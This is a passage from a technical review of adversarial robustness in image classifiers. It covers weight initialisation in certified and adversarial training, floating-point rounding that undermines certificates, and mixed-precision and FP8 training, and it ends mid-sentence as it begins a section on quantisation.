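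Training finds a different network. Vardi and colleagues studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every example correctly, gradient flow drives the loss towards zero, and the weights settle into a fixed direction while their length grows without limit. That direction satisfies the optimality conditions for the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. Vardi and colleagues showed that every network meeting these conditions is fragile if the inner products between examples stay bounded and the number of examples grows in proportion to d. A perturbation of constant length then changes the predicted class of every example. The perturbation is the same for every example, up to its sign, and is a multiple of the sum of the examples, with those in the negative class subtracted.

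The result holds for any initialiser that lets training reach zero loss. It also shows a weakness in arguments about robustness that rely on norms. As training continues, the weights and the product of their norms grow without limit, but the predictions and their robustness stabilise.

The proof applies only to small datasets. Even if the examples are exactly perpendicular, it allows only about d/3 of them, or 1,024 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and real photographs are far from perpendicular. In experiments, however, Vardi and colleagues' perturbation still changed the predicted class of almost all examples when the dataset had many more than d examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the negative result to clustered data, where the trained network classifies new examples well but is still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

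In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) studied small initial weights. Their data consist of K clusters, several in each of two classes, with perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin. They conjecture, with partial proofs and supporting experiments, that a wide two-layer ReLU network learns only the average direction of each class if its initial weights are small enough. An attacker can fool such a network by moving an input slightly more than 1/√K, which is 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.10 for a hundred.

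A better solution exists here too, in which each unit learns the centre of one cluster. The network then withstands perturbations up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres, for any number of clusters. Min and Vidal expect training to find this solution from the same small initial weights if a polynomial version of ReLU replaces the ordinary one. The polynomial version reduces a unit's response to inputs that point away from its weights, which encourages units to specialise. Shallow networks with this kind of activation were also much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets. This improvement came from changing the activation function, which is part of the architecture rather than a framework-level setting.

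Changing the training objective can also change the solution that training converges to. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses adversarial training of logistic regression, a linear classifier, against ℓ∞ attacks. Gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction that separates the classes with the largest margin after the attack. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues required a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with √d, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that could mean a learning rate of about 10⁻²⁴. The new proof covers the constant learning rates that people use in practice. In this linear case, the part of the weights that does not point in the robust direction, including whatever remains of the initial weights, becomes negligible relative to the rest.

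These results are consistent with the experiments on large initial weights. Reducing oversized initial weights can remove the sensitivity that comes from their randomness, but the network still learns fragile features in standard training. On CIFAR-10, a strong attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 can bring accuracy close to zero by exploiting those features alone, so smaller initial weights help little there without adversarial training.

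### Testing the scale on CIFAR-10

For adversarial training on photographs, the best evidence so far is indirect. When Gowal and colleagues rebuilt two PyTorch recipes in JAX, robust accuracy changed by less than half a point, even though they thought the initialisation might have differed slightly. That comparison covers only small differences between working initialisers, not initial weights that are five times too large.

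A direct test would fit the procedure described earlier. For each seed, the experimenter draws one set of He weights for a ResNet-18 and trains copies with those weights multiplied by factors such as 0.4, 1 and 2.5. The 0.4 multiplier brings the standard deviation close to PyTorch's default for linear layers. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each multiplier is essential, because batch normalisation makes the scale of most layers act like a learning rate.

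The final layer is worth comparing separately. No batch normalisation follows it, so its scale directly sets the size of the first logits and hence the first gradients. The Keras and PyTorch defaults for this layer also differ by a factor of 2.4.

Much larger multipliers would probably produce failures that have little to do with robustness. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports that when all the starting weights of fully connected networks were 5 or 10 times their normal size, training on a subset of CIFAR-10 became highly unstable and diverged at many small learning rates.

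A sensible range of scales also leaves out initial weights that already contain useful structure, such as those of a network that is robust at a smaller perturbation budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), starting from such a network's weights made adversarial training feasible at larger budgets.

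## Initial weights for adversarial and certified training

Changing the initial weights helps a little when training already aims at robustness. In certified training, a special initialiser adds less than one percentage point of certified accuracy, and only alongside other changes. In adversarial training, starting from weights that are already robust at a small perturbation budget makes it possible to train at much larger budgets, but producing those weights takes a full run of adversarial training.

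### How intervals certify an image

Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss that any attack within the budget could cause, then adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Most current methods rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which starts from the interval of values the attacker could give each pixel and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer.

If the input intervals of a linear layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, its output intervals have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W is the weight matrix, b is the bias vector, and |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. To pass an interval through ReLU, IBP applies ReLU to both endpoints.

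For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. One unit computes the sum of the inputs and another computes their difference. After ReLU, the final layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's to get a score.

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
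| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Score | 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Suppose the network picks the correct class whenever the score is above 0.5. The score never drops below 0.6, so no attack within the budget can succeed. IBP cannot prove this, because its lower bound is 0.4. It reaches that figure by combining the lowest value of the first unit, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest value of the second, which requires x₁ = 0.6.

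In exact arithmetic the intervals can be too wide but never too narrow, so an image that passes is certainly robust. Tighter methods exist, but networks trained with them usually have lower certified accuracy. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to harder optimisation problems.

### Why the intervals explode

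The width of a unit's interval is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of the corresponding weight. In an ordinary forward pass, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so a sum of n terms grows roughly in proportion to √n. Widths are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and their sum grows in proportion to n. Ordinary initialisers make the weights proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the signal steady but multiplies the widths by a factor proportional to √n at every layer.

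Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out the exact factor. For a layer with n inputs and random weights w that are symmetric about zero, the average width grows from one layer to the next by

(n/2) · E|w|

The factor of one half arises because ReLU halves the width of a unit's interval on average. The interval is equally likely to be centred at c or −c, and the widths after ReLU in those two cases always add up to the width before ReLU.

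| Initialiser | Growth factor | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | √n / 4 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 45 |
| Orthogonal | no simple formula | 9.6 | 13.5 | 72 |
| He, normal distribution | √(n/π) | 13.5 | 19.1 | 102 |

Shi and colleagues label the first row Xavier initialisation, but √n/4 is the factor for weights drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which is PyTorch's default.

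Their main network, CNN-7, has five convolutional layers and a hidden linear layer with 32,768 inputs. The growth factors between the first hidden layer and the last multiply to about 117,000 under PyTorch's default and about 7 million under He initialisation. Intervals that wide certify nothing and provide little useful signal for training. Earlier researchers worked around the problem by raising the perturbation budget from zero very slowly, sometimes over hundreds of epochs.

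### An initialiser that keeps widths constant

Shi and colleagues chose the starting weights so that the growth factor is exactly 1. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average size of a weight is σ√(2/π). Setting (n/2) · σ√(2/π) = 1 gives

σ = √(2π) / n

These weights are much smaller than those under He initialisation. With 576 inputs, σ is 0.0044 instead of 0.059, and with 32,768 inputs it is 0.000076 instead of 0.0078.

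Smaller weights do not make an untrained ReLU network without biases easier to certify, because the margins between classes shrink by the same factor as the interval widths. Mao and colleagues therefore measure the width of the narrowest correct interval divided by the width that IBP computes. In the small example above, this ratio is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. Rescaling the weights does not change the ratio either, so the starting scale matters only through its effect on training.

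Batch normalisation cancels a layer's starting scale in both the outputs and the interval widths. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken their initialiser, but they still measured narrower intervals with it in a network with batch normalisation after every hidden layer. In the first epoch, the intervals at the last layer were about 110 times narrower than with ordinary initialisation. Within a few epochs, the difference had shrunk to a factor of about two.

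A likely explanation is that small weights change faster relative to their size. Shi and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser whose first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.0005. That is more than six times the typical starting weight in the layer with 32,768 inputs, so one update nearly erases the initial values there. Under PyTorch's default initialisation, the same step changes a typical weight in that layer by about a sixth. If this explanation is right, the initialiser acts partly like a higher learning rate early in training, and tuning the learning rate might give some of the same benefit.

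### The initialiser's own contribution

Shi and colleagues introduced the initialiser along with batch normalisation after every hidden layer and two regularisers, which are extra terms in the loss. One regulariser penalises layers whose intervals are much wider than the input's. The other discourages training from narrowing the intervals by permanently switching off most ReLU units, which wastes them. Both fade out as the budget rises to its final value.

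They also tested the changes separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Batch normalisation | New initialiser | Regularisers | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 29.82 ± 0.18 | 30.57 ± 0.28 |
| every hidden layer | no | no | 30.12 ± 0.10 | 32.99 ± 0.29 |
| every hidden layer | yes | no | 30.40 ± 0.35 | 32.37 ± 0.34 |
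| every hidden layer | no | yes | 30.71 ± 0.28 | 33.66 ± 0.38 |
| every hidden layer | yes | yes | 31.19 ± 0.24 | 34.42 ± 0.32 |

With 160 epochs, the initialiser lowered certified accuracy by 0.62 points without the regularisers and raised it by 0.76 points with them. Both differences are probably real, since each has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that the tiny weights reduce the variation in the network's outputs, which hurts early in training, when the budget is near zero and certified training resembles standard training. The width regulariser can then build on the narrower initial bounds.

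Batch normalisation made the largest difference in the longer schedule, 2.4 points, but it is part of the architecture, and the regularisers change the training objective. Only the initialiser counts as a framework-level setting. Its largest gain was three-quarters of a point, and it made no significant difference to CROWN-IBP, a related method that uses tighter bounds early in training.

The initialiser does not account for most of the saving in training time either. The best earlier results for ordinary convolutional networks took 2,000 to 3,200 epochs and reached a certified accuracy of about 33%. Shi and colleagues averaged 34.42% in 160 epochs, with a best run of 34.97%. But the network with full batch normalisation and ordinary initial weights also reached 33% in 160 epochs.

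Choosing the wrong ordinary initialiser can lower accuracy by more than the special one raises it. When Shi and colleagues trained the network with full batch normalisation from He initialisation instead of the default, its certified accuracy fell from 32.99% to 31.93%. The drop of 1.06 points is several times its standard error if both figures come from five runs. He initialisation is a routine choice for ReLU networks, so someone could easily lose that point without noticing. The comparison used one learning rate, so a higher rate might recover some of the loss.

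### What later benchmarks kept

The initialiser has become standard in certified training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) applied it to all six certified methods it compared. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also used it for every network, while searching automatically for the best learning rate, schedule, optimiser, regulariser weight and other settings. Neither benchmark therefore shows how much the initialiser contributes to a well-tuned method.

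In the benchmarks, certified accuracy has risen little at the customary budget. With better tuning and a stronger verifier, plain IBP reached 35.28% in *CTBENCH* and 35.35% in the 2026 study. Newer methods that mix interval bounds with adversarial attacks also reach about 35%. At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen more, from 52.85% for Shi and colleagues' version of IBP to about 64.5% for the best newer methods. Most of that rise comes from the newer loss functions, since tuned IBP reaches only 55.99%.

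Kaulen and colleagues found a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points across training seeds. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 0.76 points would require about seven runs per arm. They also found that researchers commonly tune certified training on the test images, which inflates the results.

Researchers have not generally carried the initialiser over to adversarial training. *CTBENCH* starts its adversarially trained networks from a version of He initialisation. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) uses PyTorch's default for such networks, except in experiments that compare interval bounds. This makes sense, because adversarial training computes the loss on perturbed images and has no interval widths to control. Certified training also gave lower accuracy on unaltered images in *CTBENCH*, where the best certified method at 8/255 classified 54% of them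 correctly, compared with 79% for adversarial training. However, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for the adversarially trained networks within 1,000 seconds each.

### Robust starting weights for large budgets

Adversarial training is also hard to start when the budget is large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban trained networks from random weights at a range of budgets. On MNIST, the loss on perturbed training images no longer fell at budgets above about 0.35 on a 0-to-1 scale. On CIFAR-10, the limit was about 16/255.

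At a perturbation budget of 0.4 on MNIST, it did not help to use Glorot initialisation, try two optimisers with several learning rates, vary the batch size from 16 to 10,000, use a larger network or change the PGD settings. Starting from the weights produced by standard training did not work either.

Training succeeded when they started from a network that was already robust at a smaller budget. They took a network adversarially trained on MNIST at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4. It then classified 98% of unaltered digits correctly and kept 90% accuracy under PGD at 0.4. A network trained only at 0.3 kept 15%. On CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 and PGD with 200 steps, the results were:

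| Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The large gains at 16/255 and 32/255 are measured against a baseline that had never trained at those budgets. A fairer comparison for the second row would be a network trained at 16/255 from random weights, since that budget is near the largest at which such training still works. The last network's 16% accuracy is not much better than guessing among ten classes. Shaeiri and colleagues did not test the CIFAR-10 networks with stronger attacks, reasoning that the networks' accuracy was already low. A stronger attack could remove the three-point gain at 8/255, which came with a twelve-point loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

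More thorough tests of the MNIST networks showed that one result was false. A network trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and then 0.5 seemed to keep 80% accuracy under attacks at 0.5. No network can be that robust, because an attacker with this budget can turn every pixel the same grey, erasing the digit. PGD with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations cut the accuracy to 30%, and a version that used the gradient itself instead of its sign cut it to between 14% and 20%. These attacks barely affected the network trained at 0.4.

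To see why the initial weights matter, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. From a random start, the loss curved smoothly down to the solution for small perturbation budgets but not for large ones. The curve for large budgets was again close to a simple bowl when training started from robust weights. This is weak evidence because it covers only one line through a space of millions of weights, but it fits the failures from random starts.

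A framework's default initialiser needs only the layer's size and works for any dataset. The robust starting weights for CIFAR-10 came from 150 epochs of adversarial training on the same images, with about ten attack steps per batch, and were made for one particular architecture. Using them amounts to a longer training run in two stages, with a larger perturbation budget in the second, so a fair baseline should get the same total computation.

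Shaeiri and colleagues' results with an alternative method suggest that gradually raising the budget matters more than the stored weights. On MNIST, they started from random weights and raised the budget by 0.01 per epoch. The network reached 91% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, slightly better than the network that started from robust weights. None of the schedules they tried on CIFAR-10 worked well. Certified training also raises the budget gradually, and Shi and colleagues describe its long warm-up as a slow way of finding a better initialisation.

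### When rounding breaks a certificate

An IBP certificate is a proof about exact arithmetic, but the verifier and the network both run in floating point. If the verifier calculates that the correct class leads by at least 0.0000001, rounding in that calculation could account for the whole lead. Rounding in the deployed network could also change the prediction.

In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit this by searching for inputs that a verifier only just declared robust, and finding perturbations within the budget that changed the network's prediction. In 2022 Jiankai Jin and colleagues devised a search for such perturbations just inside the certified radius. It succeeded more than half the time against random linear classifiers, for which the radius is exact in theory, and less often against neural networks.

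The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting interval always contains the exact answer, but it may not contain the number the deployed network computes. In the earlier example of adding 2,048, 1 and 1 in FP16, a verifier that adds the two 1s first gets exactly 2,050, so its interval is a single point. A deployed kernel that adds from left to right gets 2,048, which is outside the interval.

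In 2025 Attila Szász and colleagues exploited this gap by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently on the deployed system than in the verifier. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A certificate therefore holds only for the kernels and number formats that the verifier accounted for.

A verifier can cover every order of addition by widening its intervals to allow for rounding error. In a sum of n terms, this error is at most about n · u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where u is the format's largest relative rounding error. For 32,768 terms in FP32, that is 0.2% of the sum of absolute values. Widening the intervals takes little extra computation, but the widening builds up from layer to layer, and images with small margins lose their certificates. If the kernel accumulates in FP16, the same formula gives 16 times the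 sum of absolute values, which is too loose a bound to be useful. Integer sums in quantised networks avoid the problem as long as they do not overflow.

The allowance must also match the numerical format in use, so a certificate computed for FP32 does not cover a network that runs with TF32 enabled. PyTorch allows TF32 by default in convolutions, and it can change each product by about 0.1%, thousands of times more than FP32 rounding does.

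These failures hardly affect a comparison between two initialisers, because few ordinary test images have margins as small as a rounding error. But they do matter when someone relies on a certificate for protection, since an attacker can search for inputs where it fails.

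## Training in 16-bit and 8-bit floating point

Lower floating-point precision makes adversarial training faster, but the available experiments give no good reason to think it makes the trained network more robust. FP16 can weaken the attack that generates the training examples, because very small gradients round to zero. The same rounding during testing makes a network look more robust than it is.

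### One training step in mixed precision

*Training with Mixed-Precision Floating-Point Assignments* (Lee, Sharma and Aiken, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the framework keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and rounds copies of the weights and the layer's inputs to a lower precision before each convolution or matrix multiplication. PyTorch's torch.amp keeps the outputs of these operations in low precision too. These outputs include the gradient that an attack needs, which the first layer's backward pass produces.

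In adversarial training with FP16, a step goes as follows:

1. The framework rounds the perturbed images to FP16 for the first layer, runs the forward pass and computes the loss, normally as an average over the batch.
2. The backward pass carries the gradient back to the images. The first layer's kernel writes each pixel's gradient in FP16, and the framework then converts it to FP32.
3. The attack takes the sign of each gradient, moves the pixel and clips the change to the budget. PGD repeats these three steps several times.
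4. A last forward and backward pass on the finished images gives the gradients for the weights.

Step 4 usually includes loss scaling, which keeps small gradients from underflowing. The program multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass, which makes every gradient larger by the same factor, and divides the weight gradients by that constant in FP32 before the update. The attack has its own backward passes, so its pixel gradients can still underflow unless the programmer scales the loss there too.

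### How a pixel's gradient becomes zero

Suppose the loss on one image has a gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with respect to some pixel. Averaging the loss over a batch of 256 divides that gradient by 256, giving about 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. The table shows what happens to this number in each format. *Mixed Precision Training With 8-bit Floating Point* (Mellempudi, Das and colleagues, 2019) lists the same limits for FP32, FP16 and the E5M2 version of FP8.

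| Format | Smallest positive number | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| BF16 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, to within 0.4% |
| FP16 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |

FP16 rounds a gradient to zero if its magnitude is below half the smallest positive FP16 number. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not change that pixel. Converting the gradient to FP32 afterwards does not recover the lost value. Averaging the loss over a batch of 256 divides each gradient by 256, so the attack does not change any pixel whose gradient was below about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ in magnitude before averaging.

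BF16 avoids the problem because it has as many exponent bits as FP32 and so covers almost the same range. But BF16 is coarse enough that an attack step of less than about half a grey level can be lost to rounding if the program stores the perturbed image in that format. The image and the perturbation should stay in FP32.

Losing these gradients should do little harm for most images, because they belong to the pixels that affect the loss least. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image had gradients just below the threshold and the loss were linear, moving every value by 8/255 would raise the loss by only about 0.0007 (3,072 × 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.031). By comparison, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

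The harm could be greater when gradients also underflow deeper in the network, because that removes their contribution to every pixel at once. It could also be greater when the network is extremely confident about an image. The gradient may then be close to zero at the starting point, so PGD makes no progress even though the loss rises steeply a little further away. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than standardly trained ones, so this should affect them less.

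### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to use loss scaling in the attack as well. Multiplying the loss by 1,024 turns a gradient of 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ into 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign doesn't need to divide by 1,024 afterwards. If the constant is too large, gradients above FP16's maximum of 65,504 become infinite and can lead to invalid values. Mixed-precision tools typically skip a weight update when they find such values, but a hand-written attack needs its own check, or it may pass a corrupted image on to training.

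Summing the loss over the batch instead of averaging it restores the original 5 × 10⁻⁶. For a batch of 256, this is the same as loss scaling with a constant of 256.

Running the attack in FP32 is the safest option, but it loses most of the speedup from mixed precision because, with seven-step PGD, seven of the eight forward and backward passes are part of the attack.

An experimenter can check whether any of this is necessary by computing the pixel gradients for one batch in both FP16 and FP32 and counting how many are zero only in FP16.

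### Attack strength, batch size and precision

In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, Redgrave and Crum (2023) measured how batch size and precision affect an attack. They attacked four ready-made ImageNet networks in TensorFlow, using the 10,000 photographs of ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same classes. They ran a one-step attack and a 32-step version of PGD, each with one limit on the change in the ℓ∞ norm (8/256) and another in the Euclidean norm (0.5), which measures the change's overall length. They varied the batch size from 1 to 128 and averaged five runs of each experiment.

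Larger batches made the attacks weaker even in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest drop was for Euclidean PGD against the InceptionV3 network, whose success rate fell from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% in batches of 128. When Redgrave and Crum summed the loss instead of averaging it, the drop disappeared. With the averaged loss, 16-bit attacks were weaker than 32-bit ones at every batch size. In large batches, 16-bit attacks with a summed loss were often stronger than 32-bit attacks with an averaged one.

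Redgrave and Crum attribute the drop to vanishing gradients. That is plausible for 16-bit arithmetic, but underflow is unlikely to cause a nine-point drop in FP32. Their batch sizes were all powers of two, and dividing a binary floating-point number by a power of two such as 128 only lowers its exponent, so no digits are lost unless the result is below about 10⁻³⁸. A more likely cause is the way Euclidean attacks set their step length. They divide the gradient by its length, and attack software commonly includes a small constant in this calculation to avoid dividing by zero. Once averaging over the batch has made the gradient smaller than that constant, the attack takes shorter steps. This would also explain why the drop was much smaller for the ℓ∞ attacks, which use only the gradient's signs. Redgrave and Crum did not test this explanation.

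They warn that the same weakness during adversarial training could produce less robust networks, but they did not train any. They also consider the summed loss awkward for training because it would require retuning the step size and other settings. Most adversarial training can easily avoid this by summing the loss for the attack and averaging it for the weight update. This does not work for "free" adversarial training, a faster method, because it takes both gradients from a single backward pass, but ordinary loss scaling does.

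### Why the test should run in FP32

A 16-bit test can overestimate a network's robustness for the same reasons. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained its networks in half precision (FP16) but always tested them in single precision (FP32), explaining that inaccurate half-precision gradients can cause this overestimate. This is another reason to attack the weights from every arm in FP32, with TF32 switched off.

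Even FP32 is sometimes too imprecise to compute the gradients an attack needs, as defensive distillation showed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, attributes zero gradients in its attacks to 32-bit and TF32 arithmetic in PyTorch.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how such errors depend on the logits. For an image that the network classifies correctly as y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

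∇ₓL = Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i and zᵢ is its logit. If the correct class is far ahead, every pᵢ in the sum is tiny, and rounding errors can be as large as the gradient itself. Yu and colleagues' remedy is to multiply all the logits by t/Δ before computing the loss, where Δ is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. The lead then always equals t, however confident the network is.

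An earlier version of the method used t = 1, which its creators chose by experiment. The new version uses the t that maximises the main term of the gradient relative to the error. With two classes, that term is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. With more classes, the best value also depends on the other logits. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues found the new loss more effective than cross-entropy, DLR and their earlier version. For comparing number formats, this kind of loss or DLR is a better choice than plain cross-entropy, because neither depends on the overall scale of the logits.

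### What mixed precision gained in speed

Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020) made mixed precision popular in adversarial training. Their main result was that training with one-step FGSM works well if each perturbation starts from a random point. They added mixed precision and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which let them train for far fewer epochs.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 on four consumer GPUs, FGSM training took 14.59 hours in single precision and 12.14 in mixed precision, a saving of 17%. Free adversarial training went from 52.20 hours to 38.76, a saving of 26%. Training for fewer epochs saved much more time than mixed precision did, since the FGSM method needed 15 epochs and the free method 92.

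Wong and colleagues write that mixed precision speeds up free adversarial training "without hurting performance", but they give no robust accuracies for the same method at both precisions. Their CIFAR-10 results allow only a rough comparison with the figures that earlier researchers had published:

| Training method | Earlier result | With mixed precision and the new schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training | 46.33% | 46.18% |
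| Seven-step PGD | 45.80% | 50.69% |

The architecture and the learning-rate schedule changed along with the precision, and Wong and colleagues used a stronger test attack. The five-point rise for PGD therefore doesn't show whether the number format affects robustness.

The CIFAR-10 runs are still informative because they used 16-bit arithmetic without loss scaling, as Wong and colleagues had seen no problems that required it. With their batch size of 128, an attack that averages the loss would have ignored pixels with gradients below about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Their best FGSM-trained network still kept 46.06% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Underflow evidently did not ruin the training, as the estimate of its effect on the loss suggests, but a matched FP32 run could have shown a smaller loss.

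The best evidence on BF16 comes from large networks trained on TPUs, where JAX by default rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication to BF16, even when the program stores them in FP32. Gowal's group and Wu and colleagues both trained in JAX on TPUs. If they kept the default, most of the arithmetic in their adversarial training was BF16 multiplication, and BF16 would be good enough for some of the most robust networks. Neither group compared it with full FP32, so their results can't show that BF16 improves robustness.

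### The claim that cheap hardware improves robustness

Meyers (2025) concludes in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, that low-cost, low-precision hardware can improve adversarial robustness without sacrificing accuracy. The supporting experiments compared three NVIDIA GPUs: the P100, the V100 and the newer L4, which NVIDIA markets for running trained networks. Meyers and colleagues trained one type of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 1,000 trials for each combination of dataset and GPU. In each trial, they attacked 100 images with the fast gradient method, the one-step attack behind FGSM.

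The experiments did not compare number formats in training. Bit depth varied only through feature squeezing, a defence that rounds the input image to fewer levels, and only on the L4. The L4 may also have used TF32 for convolutions, which the two older GPUs do not support. But the GPUs also differ in age, speed, memory and price, so any effect of precision cannot be separated from the effect of the GPU.

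Accuracy under attack was the same on all three GPUs and no better than chance, at about 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred, so by the usual measure none of the GPUs made the networks robust.

The reported gain is in survival time, a statistical estimate of how long an attack runs before it causes an error. Survival time was about 20% longer on the L4. But an attack takes longer on a slower GPU, and the L4 has a third of the V100's memory bandwidth. Meyers and colleagues tried to allow for this by including the network's prediction time in their statistical model. That may not remove the whole difference, because the attack also needs a backward pass, which can slow down by a different factor. In any case, an attacker who has a copy of the network can run the attack on a faster GPU.

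Meyers reports a 75% cost saving relative to the V100, but the hourly prices in the thesis, $0.81 and $2.55, give a saving of 68%. Price and speed explain the result better than numerical precision does.

### Training in FP8

FP8 training now works well for language models. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with two billion weights on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using consumer GPUs and FP8 from the first step. It rounded the inputs of the linear layers' matrix multiplications to E4M3, and these multiplications made up 72% of the computation. It kept the core of the attention mechanism in BF16, and the master weights and other sensitive quantities in BF16 or FP32.

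Luo and colleagues kept numbers within E4M3's narrow range by giving each group of 128 activations or gradients, and each 128 × 128 block of weights, its own scale. In matched runs at five model sizes, FP8 raised the validation loss by 0.0031 to 0.0039 relative to BF16. They estimate that a BF16 run would reach the same loss as the FP8 run with 98% of the computation. At the model size where they measured speed, FP8 training was 1.36 times as fast as BF16, or 1.34 times after allowing for the higher loss.

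Image classifiers can also train in FP8. In 2019 Mellempudi and colleagues simulated E5M2 arithmetic on ImageNet and got 75.70% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 75.47% in FP32. The network failed to train with a loss-scaling constant of 1,000, lost 2.3% accuracy at 4,000 and matched FP32 only at 10,000. Lee and colleagues found that 8-bit training was less dependable for small networks on CIFAR-100. Some failed to train when almost all numbers were 8-bit, and some still lost more than one point of accuracy when only the inputs to multiplications were 8-bit.

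These three groups measured loss and ordinary accuracy, and did not attack their networks. Adversarial training in FP8 would raise two further problems. First, E4M3 is so coarse that it would erase or exaggerate most perturbations, so the first layer should stay in 16 bits or more. Mellempudi and colleagues already kept the first and last layers in 16 bits to preserve ordinary accuracy. Second, gradients in the attack can underflow. In E5M2 without loss scaling, a gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁶ becomes zero even before averaging. Giving each small group of gradients its own scale largely solves this, because dividing every gradient by 256 changes the scale by the same factor. A gradient then becomes zero only if it is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the largest in its group.

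FP4 has only 16 codes, so both problems would be more severe.

### What the saved time can buy

No known mechanism would let low precision directly improve robustness by much. Underflow weakens the training attack, which would tend to reduce robustness. Rounding adds small errors to the arithmetic, but even the much larger random noise that Goodfellow and colleagues added to the pixels gave almost no protection.

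The indirect benefit, from training longer in the same time, is easier to estimate. When Wu and colleagues trained three times as long, robust accuracy rose by 1.2 points. If the gain grows with the logarithm of training time, FP8's net speed-up of 1.34 over BF16 would add about 0.3 points, and the 17% of training time that Wong and colleagues saved on ImageNet would add about 0.2. These estimates are rough, and gains that small would be hard to detect with fewer than a dozen runs per arm. They also assume plenty of training data, which Wu and colleagues had. With only CIFAR-10's own images, robust accuracy on the test set eventually falls as adversarial training continues (robust overfitting).

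In that case, the saved time is better spent on a stronger training attack or a larger network. In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher with seven-step PGD than in the best FGSM run, but training took nearly six times as long.

Tests of a number format should include two comparisons. Training a model in each format with the same number of epochs and attack steps shows how precision affects robustness. Training each model for the same GPU time shows whether the faster format is worth using.

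## Training with quantised weights and activations

Quantised networks, which compute with a small set of rounded numbers, often look far more robust than full-precision networks. Attacks that work around the rounding have removed almost all of this advantage. In the few comparisons where researchers trained both kinds adversarially and changed little else, the quantised networks were about 2 to 8 percentage points less robust.

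### Rounding to a few levels

Uniform quantisation rounds each number to the nearest of several evenly spaced levels. For a number x between 0 and 1 and a width of n bits, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give the rule

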